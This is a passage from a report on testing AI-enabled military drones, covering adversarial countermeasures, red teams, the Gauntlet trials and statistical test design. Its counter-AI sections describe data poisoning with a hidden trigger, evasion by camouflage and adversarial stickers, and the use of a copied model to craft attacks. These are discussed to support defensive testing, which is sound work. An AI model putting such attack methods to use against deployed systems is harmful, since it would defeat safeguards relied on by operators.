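
The directive excludes unarmed platforms such as the example drone. DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), has no such exclusion. Its counter-AI requirement belongs to live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and, for weapons, how much damage it does. Those tests must include four kinds of attack:

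- Data poisoning is the manipulation of data used to train, validate or test a model.
- Evasion is a deliberate attempt to deceive a working model so that it gives wrong results. A painted pattern on a truck is an example.
- Interrogation means querying the model to obtain information from it.
- Extraction, in the security literature, usually means using a model's answers to copy the model or recover its training data.

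The manual's glossary defines extraction much more loosely, as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, which would also describe plenty of ordinary data analysis. Two test teams could do quite different things and both claim to have covered extraction, so a test plan needs its own definition.

The system of datasets described earlier can miss poisoning. Suppose someone has tampered with the training images so that the model ignores trucks with a particular marking but otherwise behaves normally. The independent test set can reveal this only if it happens to contain trucks with that marking. Withholding test data from the developers protects against a model being fitted to the test, but not against poisoning. Testers would also have to examine where the training images came from and who could alter them.

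The manual requires testers to consider attacks on the data, the model and the sensors, but says only that tests of the model as a standalone component "may" include performance under adversarial attack. It also does not specify how skilled the attackers should be or how many attempts they get, though both can determine the result.

### Specifying an adversary

"Tested under jamming" is about as informative as "tested in the heat". The effect of a jammer on the control link depends largely on how strong its signal is at the drone compared with the operator's. With similar antennas and a clear line of sight, that ratio is

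(*P*ⱼ / *P*ₒ) × (*d*ₒ / *d*ⱼ)²,

where *P*ⱼ and *P*ₒ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and *d*ⱼ and *d*ₒ are their distances from the drone. Suppose the operator transmits 1 watt from 5 kilometres away and the jammer 10 watts. From 15 kilometres, the jammer's signal at the drone is about as strong as the operator's. From 1 kilometre, it is 250 times as strong. Both flights would go into a log as "jammed".

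A complete specification of the adversary covers its equipment, its knowledge of the system, its access to the hardware, software or data, the time it has to adapt, and the number of attempts it gets.

Testers can easily overlook how many countermeasures an enemy can try. Suppose each new camouflage scheme has a 5% chance of defeating the software, independently of the others. An enemy who tries one will probably fail, but the chance that at least one works is 40% with 10 tries and 92% with 50. Attempts help only if the enemy can tell which ones worked, which is easier with access to the software. A militia without it learns from whether shells arrive, while an army with a working copy can test thousands of pictures indoors.

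If a test team makes 20 independent attempts to defeat a system and all of them fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an enemy making 20 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Three adversaries for the drone

For the drone, testers might define three opponents:

| | Militia | Army brigade | State with an intelligence service |
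|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | That drones with cameras fly overhead | Types of camera, usual height, radio frequencies | Design of the model and some of its training images |
| Access | None | One crashed drone with locked software | A working copy of the software |
| Equipment | Branches, tarpaulins, smoke | Nets, 30 decoys, two 10-watt jammers | The brigade's equipment, printed patterns, a cyber unit |
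| Time to adapt | A month between changes | A week | A year beforehand, then a day |
| Attempts | 5 flights | 20 flights | Thousands on a computer, then 20 flights |

Suppose trials give the following results, against 85% of vehicles marked when nobody interferes:

| | Militia | Army brigade | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles marked | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| Boxes that are right | 80% | 35% | 30% |
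| Reports that arrive within 2 minutes | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| Vehicles reported in time | 67% | 30% | 16% |

The last row multiplies the first and third, assuming that the operator confirms every correct box and that delays affect reports at random. Against the brigade, 40 of every 100 vehicles are never marked, and another 30 are marked but reported too late. Retraining the model would not make those 30 reports arrive on time. A better radio might, as might software that stores reports and sends them when the link returns. Against the state, the model is the first thing to fix.

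These results also show why testers should run more than the hardest case. A state with a copy of the software may never bother to counter a small reconnaissance drone, but a unit could encounter branches and tarpaulins every week, so a commander facing the militia needs to know the 67% result.

### Threat surrogates

Testers rarely have the enemy's own equipment, so they use threat surrogates, meaning equipment, software or people that stand in for it. To validate a surrogate, they compare the features that matter to the system under test with what intelligence agencies know about the real threat. Then they write down the differences and judge whether any could change the result.

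An inflatable tank may match the real tank's length to within a few centimetres and carry the right paint, which makes it a valid surrogate in a test of the daylight camera. But if the real tank's engine deck is 9°C warmer than the ground and the inflatable's is only 1°C warmer, it is not a valid surrogate in a test of the infrared camera, because the software will reject it for a difference that a better-equipped enemy could remove with a heater. Critics and officials have argued for decades over a similar question about the decoys in missile-defence tests.

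Intelligence about the threat usually comes as a range. If analysts think the enemy's jammer transmits between 5 and 20 watts, the distance from which it can produce a given effect varies by a factor of two, because distance is proportional to the square root of power. Testing at both ends of the range shows whether the uncertainty matters, and if the link holds at 20 watts, a better estimate is unnecessary.

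Surrogates can also be software. A test team without access to the real model might train a similar one on public images and develop camouflage patterns against it. If the patterns also defeat the drone, the finding is worrying, because an enemy could do the same without stealing anything. If they don't, the test shows little about what an enemy with a copy of the real model could do.

The department's manual requires verification, validation and accreditation of simulated threats. Roughly, testers check that the simulation does what its designers intended and matches reality closely enough, and an official accepts it for a stated use. An accreditation for one drone does not carry over to another with different sensors.

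### Red teams and scripted forces

A scripted opposing force follows the test plan. For example, four trucks leave the wood at 14:00, and a jammer switches on at 14:10. Because testers can repeat these events, they can compare two versions of the software fairly. However, the trucks will keep driving into view even after everyone on the opposing side has realized that staying under the trees would be better.

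A red team tries to make the system fail. Its knowledge and equipment are limited, but it chooses its own methods and can change them after every flight. The enemy regiment at Fort Irwin resembled a red team in that it could act freely. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists adversarial testing among its recommended methods, and testers can supplement human red teams with software that searches for failures automatically.

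Red teams are good at finding weaknesses, but their results are a poor measure of how large those weaknesses are. For example, a red team might try 15 ideas and find that the software marks only 7 of 20 trucks when they are parked tight against farm buildings. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 18% to 57%. The estimate is also probably too pessimistic, because the worst of 15 results is likely to be partly due to bad luck. The sensible next step is to put the method into a script and repeat it. If the software then marks 42 of 100 trucks, the interval is about 33% to 52%, and it is no longer biased by the choice of the worst result.

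Red teams, like enemies, need to see results in order to adapt. A team that learns the detection rate only from the final report can't adapt during the test, even if the rules allow it to. But a team that sees the operator's screen live has better information than most enemies would. Either level of access can be right if it matches the specified adversary, and testers should state in their report which one the team had.

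### The Gauntlet trials

The largest recent American trials of small drones are part of the Drone Dominance Program. The program is a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap one-way attack drones after a series of competitions called Gauntlets, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. The first Gauntlet brought 25 companies to Fort Benning, Georgia, for two weeks, and about 100 service members took part. Operators had only two hours of training on each system, according to SlashGear's *30,000 New Drones*.

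| | Gauntlet I, early 2026 | Gauntlet II, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest strike | 10 km | 15 km |
| Night | Optional and unranked | Part of each run |
| Jamming | None in the long-range mission | Separate electronic-warfare lane |

Skycutter, a British company, won the first Gauntlet with 99.3 points out of 100. Its drone trails a fibre-optic cable that carries control signals and video, so it has no radio link to jam. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributed the win to this design and described rivals with radio links losing control under heavy jamming. But Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* placed the long-range mission, with stationary targets at 2.5 to 10 kilometres, in a "non-jamming environment".

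The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Defense Daily doesn't specify the conditions of the urban mission, so it could have included jamming. The cable should physically make the link immune to jamming either way. But if there was no jamming, the 11.8-point lead over second-placed Neros shows only that the drone flew and hit well, and the score of 99.3 would be a poor measure of how much that immunity helps.

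Travis Metz, who managed the programme, told senators in March that the ranking was a snapshot of how the invited companies performed in missions that military users had designed, and that it did not identify the best drones in America, Tech Times reported.

Gauntlet II, at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested drones against countermeasures, which the first event seems to have lacked. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes separate lanes in which drones faced electronic warfare and controlled live engagements by counter-drone systems. A qualifying event in June had tested 79 designs from 49 companies. Terrill (2026) reported in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that those two companies scored highest in August. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon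 unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

These accounts give no separate scores for the electronic-warfare lane, and judges also weighed users' opinions and the companies' manufacturing. A unit facing heavy jamming therefore can't tell from the ranking which drone to choose. Because the lanes are separate, the organisers could publish a score for each with very little extra work.

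The Gauntlets also provide better evidence about radio links than about AI. The programme aims to field more than 200,000 AI-enabled drones by 2027, but the published accounts do not separate the software's contribution from the pilots'.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the most important wartime evidence on AI guidance under jamming. Many small attack drones lose their link to the operator in the last few hundred metres, because jammers protect the target or the drone drops below the line of sight. Software that locks on to the target can guide the drone the rest of the way without the link. In a 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare, Kateryna Bondar put the share of successful attacks at 10 to 20% with manual control and about 70 to 80% with autonomous guidance.

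At a 15% hit rate, a force needs nearly seven drones on average for each hit, compared with 1.3 at 75%. Half that gain would still be large. But these are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Crews may have saved the guided drones for easier targets, and the figures don't show how strong the jamming was on any flight.

The guidance software also gives the enemy a reason to change its methods. A jammer does little against a drone that no longer needs its link, but smoke or a convincing decoy may still defeat its camera, and a net may still catch it. Radio noise cannot affect Skycutter's cable either, but a tree or a fence can snag it. A test programme that kept adding jamming power after the enemy had switched to smoke would produce rising scores that were less and less relevant to how the drone would perform against that enemy.

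### Stickers and cardboard boxes

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The recognition software mistook it for a different sign, chosen by the researchers, in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The success rate fell by only about 15 percentage points outside the laboratory, so changes in distance and angle are not a dependable defence.

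The researchers had full access to the model, like the state in the drone example. They also tested a flat sign seen from the road. A truck has many sides, gets muddy and appears only a few dozen pixels across from above, which probably makes it harder to design a pattern that works. The experiment shows that such attacks can work on real objects, but its percentages do not apply to military vehicles.

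The other well-known case required no access to the model. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how engineers on a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency project spent six days training a detection system on US Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

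This is an anecdote about one afternoon with an early system, and eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63%. Newer software may do better. But the Marines had roughly the militia's knowledge and equipment, and in a day they found a weakness that the engineers' own data had not shown and that a scripted force would have missed, because it would have walked.

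### What "realistic and practicable" leaves out

The directive's glossary does not define "realistic" or "practicable". On a natural reading, "realistic" excludes countermeasures the adversary would have no reason to use, and "practicable" excludes those it lacks the means to use. Testers need some such limit because no system would pass a test against an enemy with unlimited knowledge and attempts.

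Testers risk excluding countermeasures merely because they seem odd. Before the Marines' trial, planners might well have dismissed somersaults and a cardboard box as unrealistic, although anyone could use either. The cost, skill and time a countermeasure requires are better grounds for exclusion, since other people can check them against intelligence about the adversary.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in major programmes and others under the office's oversight. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a third official must verify before development that plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon has been tested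 under such conditions. The standard depends on how serious an unintended engagement would be.

If the example drone carried a weapon and the operator still selected every target, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. It would still have to meet the adaptive-adversary requirement, but the countermeasures would then be chosen mostly by the service that buys it and, for a programme under oversight, by the director. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements.

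The organisations that do the testing are also changing. On 30 September 2026 the Secretary of War ordered work towards a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* links developmental testing with the office that manages unmanned systems, and operational testing with a joint task force that also handles training and deployment. People who use drones every day are likely to know the enemy's current methods better than a distant test agency, but a task force under pressure to deploy a system has a reason to call an inconvenient countermeasure impracticable.

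One safeguard is to record every excluded countermeasure and the reason for excluding it. For the drone, testers might exclude patterns designed to fool its model because the enemy has no copy of the software. If a drone then crashes behind enemy lines with its memory intact, anyone who reads the list can see that this reason no longer holds.

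## Choosing which combinations of conditions to test

Weather, tempo and countermeasures affect the drone in combination. The software may easily find a truck under a net at noon but miss it in haze, and an operator who would spot it on a quiet morning may overlook it during a surge. Testers therefore need to test conditions in combination, but there are too many combinations to try them all. In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense puts the number for one system at billions to trillions. Each new factor multiplies the total, so 20 factors with three levels each make about 3.5 billion combinations.

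Even a short list for the drone, simplified from the earlier table of conditions, gets out of hand:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Ground cover | Bare soil; crops; woodland; snow |
| Light | Bright; overcast; dusk; night |
| Countermeasure | None; net; smoke; new paint |
| Visibility | Above 10 km; 5 to 10 km; 2 to 5 km |
| Heat contrast | Above 10°C; 3 to 10°C; below 3°C |
| Distance to the vehicle | 500 m; 1,000 m; 1,500 m |
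| Boxes a minute | 2; 4; 5.5 |

These seven factors make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 5,184 combinations. At eight flights a day, flying each combination once would take 648 days, and one flight is too few to measure a detection rate.

### From a question to a test matrix

A test matrix is a table with a row for each run and a column for each factor. Design of experiments provides statistical methods for choosing the rows. A training course in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) covers the planning in roughly this order:

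1. State the question. To learn which of many conditions matter, testers run a screening test, which spreads a few runs over many factors. To learn how performance varies across the envelope, they need more runs on fewer factors.
2. Choose the response, which is the result to measure.
3. List every factor that might change the response, with help from people who have flown similar drones.
4. Decide which factors to vary, which to hold constant and which only to record.
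5. Choose a design, which determines the combinations in the rows.
6. Put the runs in random order.
7. Check the power, which is the chance that the test will reveal an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the power is too low, add runs, drop factors or find a more informative response.

Choosing a good response variable, the result recorded in each trial, can greatly reduce the number of test flights. The course recommends measurements over pass/fail results, such as a missile's miss distance instead of "hit" or "miss". For the drone, testers could record the distance at which the software first marks each vehicle. If those distances follow a bell curve and 90% of vehicles pass, estimating performance with the same precision takes roughly three times as many trials when testers count passes as when they use the distances. The distances don't measure false alarms, so testers still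 have to count those.

In the fourth step, the course has testers weigh how much each factor is likely to matter against how often its levels occur in operations. If a factor matters a good deal and has three equally common levels, they should test all three. If one level accounts for four missions in five, they can hold the factor at that level and demonstrate the others in a few runs. This is sensible for weather but risky for countermeasures, because an enemy can start using a rare countermeasure often.

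Testers often don't know which factors affect a learned model's performance. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes one way to find out. Researchers trained 31 small models to detect aircraft in satellite images, leaving one level of one factor out of each model's training images. Leaving out levels of image resolution, hour of day or biome (the type of natural landscape) significantly affected all three of their performance measures. Season affected only the detection rate. A control factor with random values had no significant effect, which is some evidence that the method doesn't find effects where there are none. But the method needs a new model for every level left out, so it soon becomes impractical for combinations of factors.

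### Run order and power

Unless test runs are in random order, the effect of practice can look like the effect of a condition, as in the first DASH experiment. The DOT&E course gives the example of a crew that fires all its short-range shots before its long-range ones. The crew improves as it goes, so its performance at long range looks better than it is.

Testers can't schedule snow at random, but they can randomise the distances, vehicles and countermeasures within each day and spread the snowy flights over as many days as possible. Eight flights on one snowy afternoon give much weaker evidence about snow than eight flights on separate snowy days, because they share the same snow, wind and perhaps smear on the lens.

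Power depends on the size of the effect compared with the scatter between runs. In one of the course's examples, testers planned 32 runs for a Navy shipboard computer network. For a factor with two levels, the plan had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as the scatter and a 54% chance of detecting an effect half that size. For a factor with four levels, the chances were 60% and 31%, partly because each level got only eight runs.

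Pass/fail results need bigger samples. Suppose the drone finds 90% of vehicles in clear air and 70% in dust. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% risk of a false finding, testers need about 62 vehicles in each condition. If the true rate in dust is 80%, they need about 200 in each. With only 20 in each, they would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting even the larger drop, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be weak evidence that dust doesn't affect detection.

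### When dust matters only at low sun

An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose thin dust does little harm under a high sun. When the sun is low and the camera faces it, the dust scatters sunlight into the lens. The software then finds these shares of vehicles:

| | Clear air | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 90% | 88% |
| Low sun | 86% | 50% |

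Testers who start with clear air and a high sun, and change one condition at a time, will find that dust lowers performance by 2 percentage points and low sun lowers it by 4. They would expect about 84% when both occur together, but the result is 50%. The average effect of dust, a drop of 19 points, is also misleading, because dust lowers performance by 2 points under a high sun and by 36 under a low sun.

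The DOT&E course includes a similar case, a 16-shot comparison of a new air-to-ground missile with an older one. The average miss distance was 41 at long range and the higher speed, and between 9 and 11 at the other three combinations of range and speed (the course gives no unit). Tests that varied only range or only speed, with the other at its lower level, would have missed the problem. The difference between the two missiles was too small to distinguish from chance.

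Interactions between conditions also appear in accidents with automated driving. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) cites a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, and another example that involved the car's angle, rain and the direction of the sun. White trucks and bright skies are both common, so testers could easily include many of each and never test them together.

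### Full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial design includes every combination of the chosen levels. With two levels each of sun, dust and ground cover, it takes eight runs. Analysts can then estimate the overall average, the effect of each factor, the three two-factor interactions and the interaction of all three factors.

This design uses each observation in several comparisons. If every run includes 16 vehicles, testers can compare 64 vehicles in dust with 64 in clear air, then divide the same 128 vehicles into 64 under a high sun and 64 under a low one. Changing one factor at a time from a common starting point would take 256 vehicles for comparisons of the same size, and would still not measure the interaction. The interaction is harder to measure than an average effect. In this design, the margin of error on the difference between dust's two effects, losses of 36 points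 and 2 points, is about twice the margin on its average effect.

A fractional factorial design omits some of the combinations. This one keeps four of the eight:

| Run | Sun | Air | Ground | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Clear | Soil | 90% |
| 2 | High | Dusty | Snow | 88% |
| 3 | Low | Clear | Snow | 86% |
| 4 | Low | Dusty | Soil | 50% |

Suppose ground cover makes no difference, so these results repeat the earlier ones for sun and dust. The average is 70% over soil and 87% over snow. Testers who trusted those averages would conclude that the software works 17 percentage points better over snow. If they did all eight runs, both averages would be 78.5%.

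The four runs can't separate the effect of the ground from the interaction of sun and dust, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations reduces it. For seven factors with two levels each, a full design takes 128 runs, but 16 well-chosen runs can separate each factor's effect from every two-factor interaction. Some of these interactions remain mixed with one another, so testers may need a few extra runs to find out which ones affect the results.

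When most interactions are small, fractional designs reduce the number of test runs while losing little information. If testers have physical reasons to expect a particular interaction, such as one between dust and low sun, they should choose a fraction that lets them estimate it separately from other effects.

### Response surfaces

If testers measure performance at only two levels of a factor, they can only draw a straight line between the results. Suppose a drone finds 95% of vehicles at 500 metres and 65% at 1,500. A straight line gives 80% at 1,000 metres. If the drone actually finds 90% in a third set of flights at that distance, performance falls slowly up to 1,000 metres and faster beyond it.

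A response surface is an equation, usually with squared terms, that describes such curves for several measured factors at once. For distance alone, with *x* = −1 at 500 metres, 0 at 1,000 and 1 at 1,500, the figures above give

detection rate = 90 − 15*x* − 10*x*².

The equation gives an estimate of 80% at 1,250 metres, a distance at which no test was flown. Adding visibility as a second factor brings the equation to six coefficients, which can be estimated with a common design that tests nine different combinations and repeats one of them to measure scatter. Response surfaces suit numerical factors such as distance and visibility better than categories such as ground cover, because there are no intermediate values between crops and snow. They also depend on performance changing smoothly between the tested points, which may not be true of learned models.

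Fitting one equation to all the data also narrows the margins of error, though the narrower margins are reliable only if the equation is roughly right. In a DOT&E example, confidence intervals from a combined analysis were 25 to 50% narrower than those calculated separately for each condition.

### Covering arrays

A covering array has a simpler purpose than a factorial design. It includes every small combination of levels at least once, so that testers have a chance to see any trouble the combination causes. The four-run table is a covering array for pairs because it includes all twelve pairs of levels, such as low sun with dust, dust with snow, and high sun with soil.

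If a failure depends on one level or one pair of levels, at least one of the four runs will contain the cause. Each run still needs enough vehicles to show the failure. If run 4 had only one vehicle, the software would have a 50% chance of finding that vehicle, and the run would then look normal.

The array contains only half of the eight possible triples, so it would miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, dust and snow together. It can also reveal a failure without identifying its cause. Run 4 is the only run that combines low sun with dust, low sun with soil, or dust with soil, so a poor detection rate there could come from any of these pairs. Testers can follow it with a run at low sun in dust over snow. If the detection rate is poor there too, low sun with dust is the likely cause.

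The drone's seven factors form 246 pairs of levels. Covering them takes at least 16 runs, because ground cover and light alone form 16 pairs and each run can include only one of those. Covering the 1,396 triples takes at least 64 runs, because the three factors with four levels form 64 triples. An array that fits all seven factors may need a few more runs than these minimums. Testers also have to exclude runs with combinations that can't occur, and make sure that any possible pairs in those runs appear in others.

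The number of runs needed to cover every pair of settings grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so adding a factor requires few extra runs. But a large number of tests does not guarantee coverage. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, checked a set of tests that engineers had written by judgement for a NASA spacecraft's software. The set missed some pairs even though it contained 7,489 tests for 82 variables, by Kuhn's (2024) count. Ten well-chosen tests would cover all the pairs if every variable had only two settings, though the spacecraft's variables may have had more, and its engineers had other purposes besides covering pairs.

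The case for testing only pairs or triples of conditions comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker cite a series of studies in which one or two variables caused most failures, and combinations of three or more caused progressively fewer. Testers can't assume that a learned model follows this pattern, because its failures may depend on four or more conditions together. An array that covers every pair of conditions is therefore a reasonable minimum for the drone, but it can't show that the software is free of failures.

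### How many trials without a failure

Some requirements set a minimum success rate for whole missions. Suppose a mission succeeds if the drone reports a column of vehicles within two minutes of its coming into view, and testers want to show that at least 90% of missions succeed. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. At any lower rate, the chance would be smaller. Testers who see 29 successes and no failures can therefore claim at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Twenty-eight successes would not be enough, because the chance would be 5.2%, slightly above the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

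In general, the number of trials without a failure is

*n* ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability).

The number rises steeply as the claim becomes more ambitious:

| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Small tests that allow no failures reject many good systems. A drone that succeeds on 95% of missions exceeds the 90% requirement, but has only a 23% chance of completing 29 missions without a failure. A programme that can run 46 missions can allow one failure at the same level of confidence, which gives such a drone a better chance of passing.

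The trials also have to be independent, so 29 flights past the same trucks in one afternoon would not support the claim.

Like the drone's average detection rate over day and night, the claim holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose the drone succeeds on 99% of ordinary missions but only 50% of those in dust at low sun. If a tenth of the trials take place in dust at low sun, the true rate for that mix is

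0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.1%,

and a claim of 90% is correct. A unit that flies 40% of its missions in dust at low sun will succeed on only 79%. If the testers avoided dust altogether, the drone would have a 75% chance of passing all 29 trials, and the result would contain no warning at all. The formula includes the number of trials but nothing about where or when they took place.

Comparing average results from two tests can mislead if the tests used different mixes of conditions. According to the DOT&E course, the average probability of mine detection in the Navy's tests of Virginia-class submarines appeared to drop between the first operational test and a later one. But the two minefields had contained different mixes of mines, and when analysts separated the results by type of mine, they found that a sonar array present in both tests had not become significantly worse.

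Testers would need a very large number of missions to make a separate claim for each combination. Showing 90% reliability in each of 16 combinations would take 464 missions without a failure, and doing so for all 5,184 would take 150,336. In practice, testers can make separate claims only for the few conditions that matter most to the unit. For the rest, they have to rely on an overall rate for a stated mix of conditions, or on an equation that combines data from different conditions.

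### Comparing training data with the place of use

Testers can use the same idea to check images that someone has already collected. Each image has a time, a place, a brightness and perhaps a label for the ground, and these can serve as factors. The combinatorial coverage of a dataset is the share of possible combinations that appear in it at least once. For combinations of *t* levels,

coverage = |*D*ₜ| / |*U*ₜ|,

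where *D*ₜ is the set of combinations in the data, *U*ₜ is the set of possible ones, and the bars mean "number of".

Tests can include every level of each condition and still miss some pairs of levels. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give the example of a vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry ground in sunshine, but not snow in sunshine, so its data contain nothing about snow glare.

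A related measure compares the training images, *S*, with images from the place where the model will work, *T*. The set difference is the share of combinations in *T* that are missing from *S*:

difference = |*T*ₜ \ *S*ₜ| / |*T*ₜ|.

A result of 0 means the training images include every combination found in the new place, and 1 means they include none.

In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) tried this on satellite images from California. The task was to decide whether each image contained an aircraft. They described each image by 12 measures of colour and brightness, divided each measure into three levels, and paired each level with "aircraft" or "no aircraft", which gave 72 possible pairs.

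| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs missing from the other region's images | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The northern set had better coverage than the southern set, although it was smaller. All eight northern pairs missing from the south involved aircraft, either in dark pictures or in pictures where colour or brightness varied a lot. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* reports that a model trained only on southern images scored 93% in the north, below the target of 98%, while a model trained on the northern set lost no accuracy on southern images. Judging by the number of images alone, a tester would have expected the model trained on the southern set to transfer better.

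Cody, Adams and colleagues then added northern images that filled gaps in the southern set, using combinations of five levels to find the gaps. Adding 146 such images raised accuracy in the north to 96%, and adding 157 chosen by a broader definition of a gap raised it to 97%. The same numbers of randomly chosen images raised it to 95% in both cases. A programme could use a similar comparison to choose which flights the drone should make before it moves from a summer training area to the Arctic.

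The advantage over random images was only one or two percentage points. With over 10,000 test images, sampling error would not explain this difference, but the researchers reported only one score for each case, and two training runs on the same data can also differ by chance. When they retrained part of the model on 80% of the northern images, it reached 98%. Choosing images by coverage therefore looks most useful when new images are expensive. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) later defined the measure formally and proposed using it to predict how a model will perform on new data.

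Critics have argued that coverage has little connection with a model's errors on natural images, and that dividing continuous measures into levels creates many combinations that never occur in nature. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) answered the first criticism by training a model on upright handwritten digits and testing it on rotated ones. When the digits were rotated 45 degrees, the model recognised 49% of the images whose pairs all appeared in the training data, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair.

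This shows that coverage can identify hard cases, but the result depended on the choice of factors. One of the four factors was a computer-generated summary of each image's appearance, and without it the researchers found no correlation between coverage and errors. If the drone's testers measure coverage by season and hour when the real difficulty is shadow, they could get a high figure and learn almost nothing from it.

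The width of the levels also matters. In the drone's list, visibility of 2 to 5 kilometres is one level, so a single image at 4.9 kilometres would mark it as covered, even though contrast at the drone's usual distance varies sixfold within that range. This kind of coverage also records only whether a combination is present, and a single image of a snow-covered truck at dusk is unlikely to improve a model much. Collecting more images may not help either. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, found that uneven data could raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not always remove the effect.

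### How the Pentagon's test office adopted these methods

Industrial and agricultural researchers had used design of experiments for decades before it became standard in American operational testing. In 2009, DOT&E and the heads of the services' operational test agencies jointly endorsed it. In October 2010, DOT&E's director, J. Michael Gilmore, told the services that he would look in their test plans for a clear goal, measurable responses that mattered to the mission, the factors that affect those responses, a method for varying the factors, and figures for statistical power and confidence. His office approved test plans for major programmes, so the services had good reason to comply.

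The office then had to teach the methods. Its course for staff who review test plans dates from 2012, and a collection the office published in July 2013 included case studies on the F-22 fighter, the Apache helicopter and the Stryker armoured vehicle. According to the course, it is a common myth that every added factor makes a test grow exponentially.

Work on AI datasets came later. In 2019, researchers began developing the code for CODEX, a tool that measures coverage and selects images to fill gaps. Early versions were for Project Maven, and DOT&E's cyber assessment programme became a major funder of CODEX. In September 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Virginia Tech held a workshop on combinatorial testing for AI. NIST (2024) lists DOT&E among the participating organisations.

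The CODEX paper says that the methods still need adapting. Software testers can run any row of a covering array, but testers with a store of recorded images can only choose among the images they have. The drone's testers face the same problem outdoors, where a row that calls for snow, dusk and smoke may have to wait until winter.

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the department's regulations require scientific test and analysis techniques, a group of methods that includes design of experiments. But the guidebook is advisory, so the drone's testers would still have to decide whether to cover pairs or triples of conditions and justify the extra flights.

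## Finding failures between the test points, and testing in simulation

Every test design leaves gaps. If testers fly the drone at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 metres, they still have to judge how well it works at 1,250. For many machines a curve through the tested points is a good guide. The Department of Defense, in its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, argues that it can be a poor guide for learned models. The argument has three premises:

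1. Designed experiments estimate performance between the tested points by interpolation.
2. Interpolation works only if performance changes continuously, and if the scatter at the tested points shows how large the errors between them can be.
3. Learned models can change their output sharply after a small change in input.

The department concludes that designed experiments tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is and to miss its worst behaviour. It supports this conclusion with reasoning but no measurements, so the premises need checking.

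### When designed experiments interpolate

Testers interpolate when they draw conclusions about conditions between the ones they tested. They do this with a response surface, which they use to predict results at distances they didn't test. Comparing snow with bare soil requires no interpolation, because the drone flew over both and the conclusion covers only those two surfaces. Testers don't fit a curve to a covering array, but they still interpolate informally when they treat one run as a test of a whole level, such as visibility from 2 to 5 kilometres.

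Testers can avoid some of this by choosing random values within each level. If every flight in the level "500 to 1,000 metres" uses a different random distance, the average result estimates the average over that level, whatever shape the curve has.

When testers do interpolate, they need performance to change smoothly between test points. In the earlier example, tests at 8:00, noon and 16:00 all gave a detection rate of 90% and missed the drop to 40% around 10:00. With 100 trucks at each of the three tested times, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 87% to 93%. With 1,000 at each, it narrows to about 89% to 91%. The narrower interval looks more reliable but is just as wrong about 10:00, because it reflects only random variation at the tested times.

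Flights every 15 minutes would catch this failure. But suppose another failure depends on sun angle, viewing direction and distance together, and occurs only in one sixteenth of each range. Dividing all three ranges into sixteenths gives 4,096 combinations, and only one of them contains the failure.

### Abrupt boxes and smooth rates

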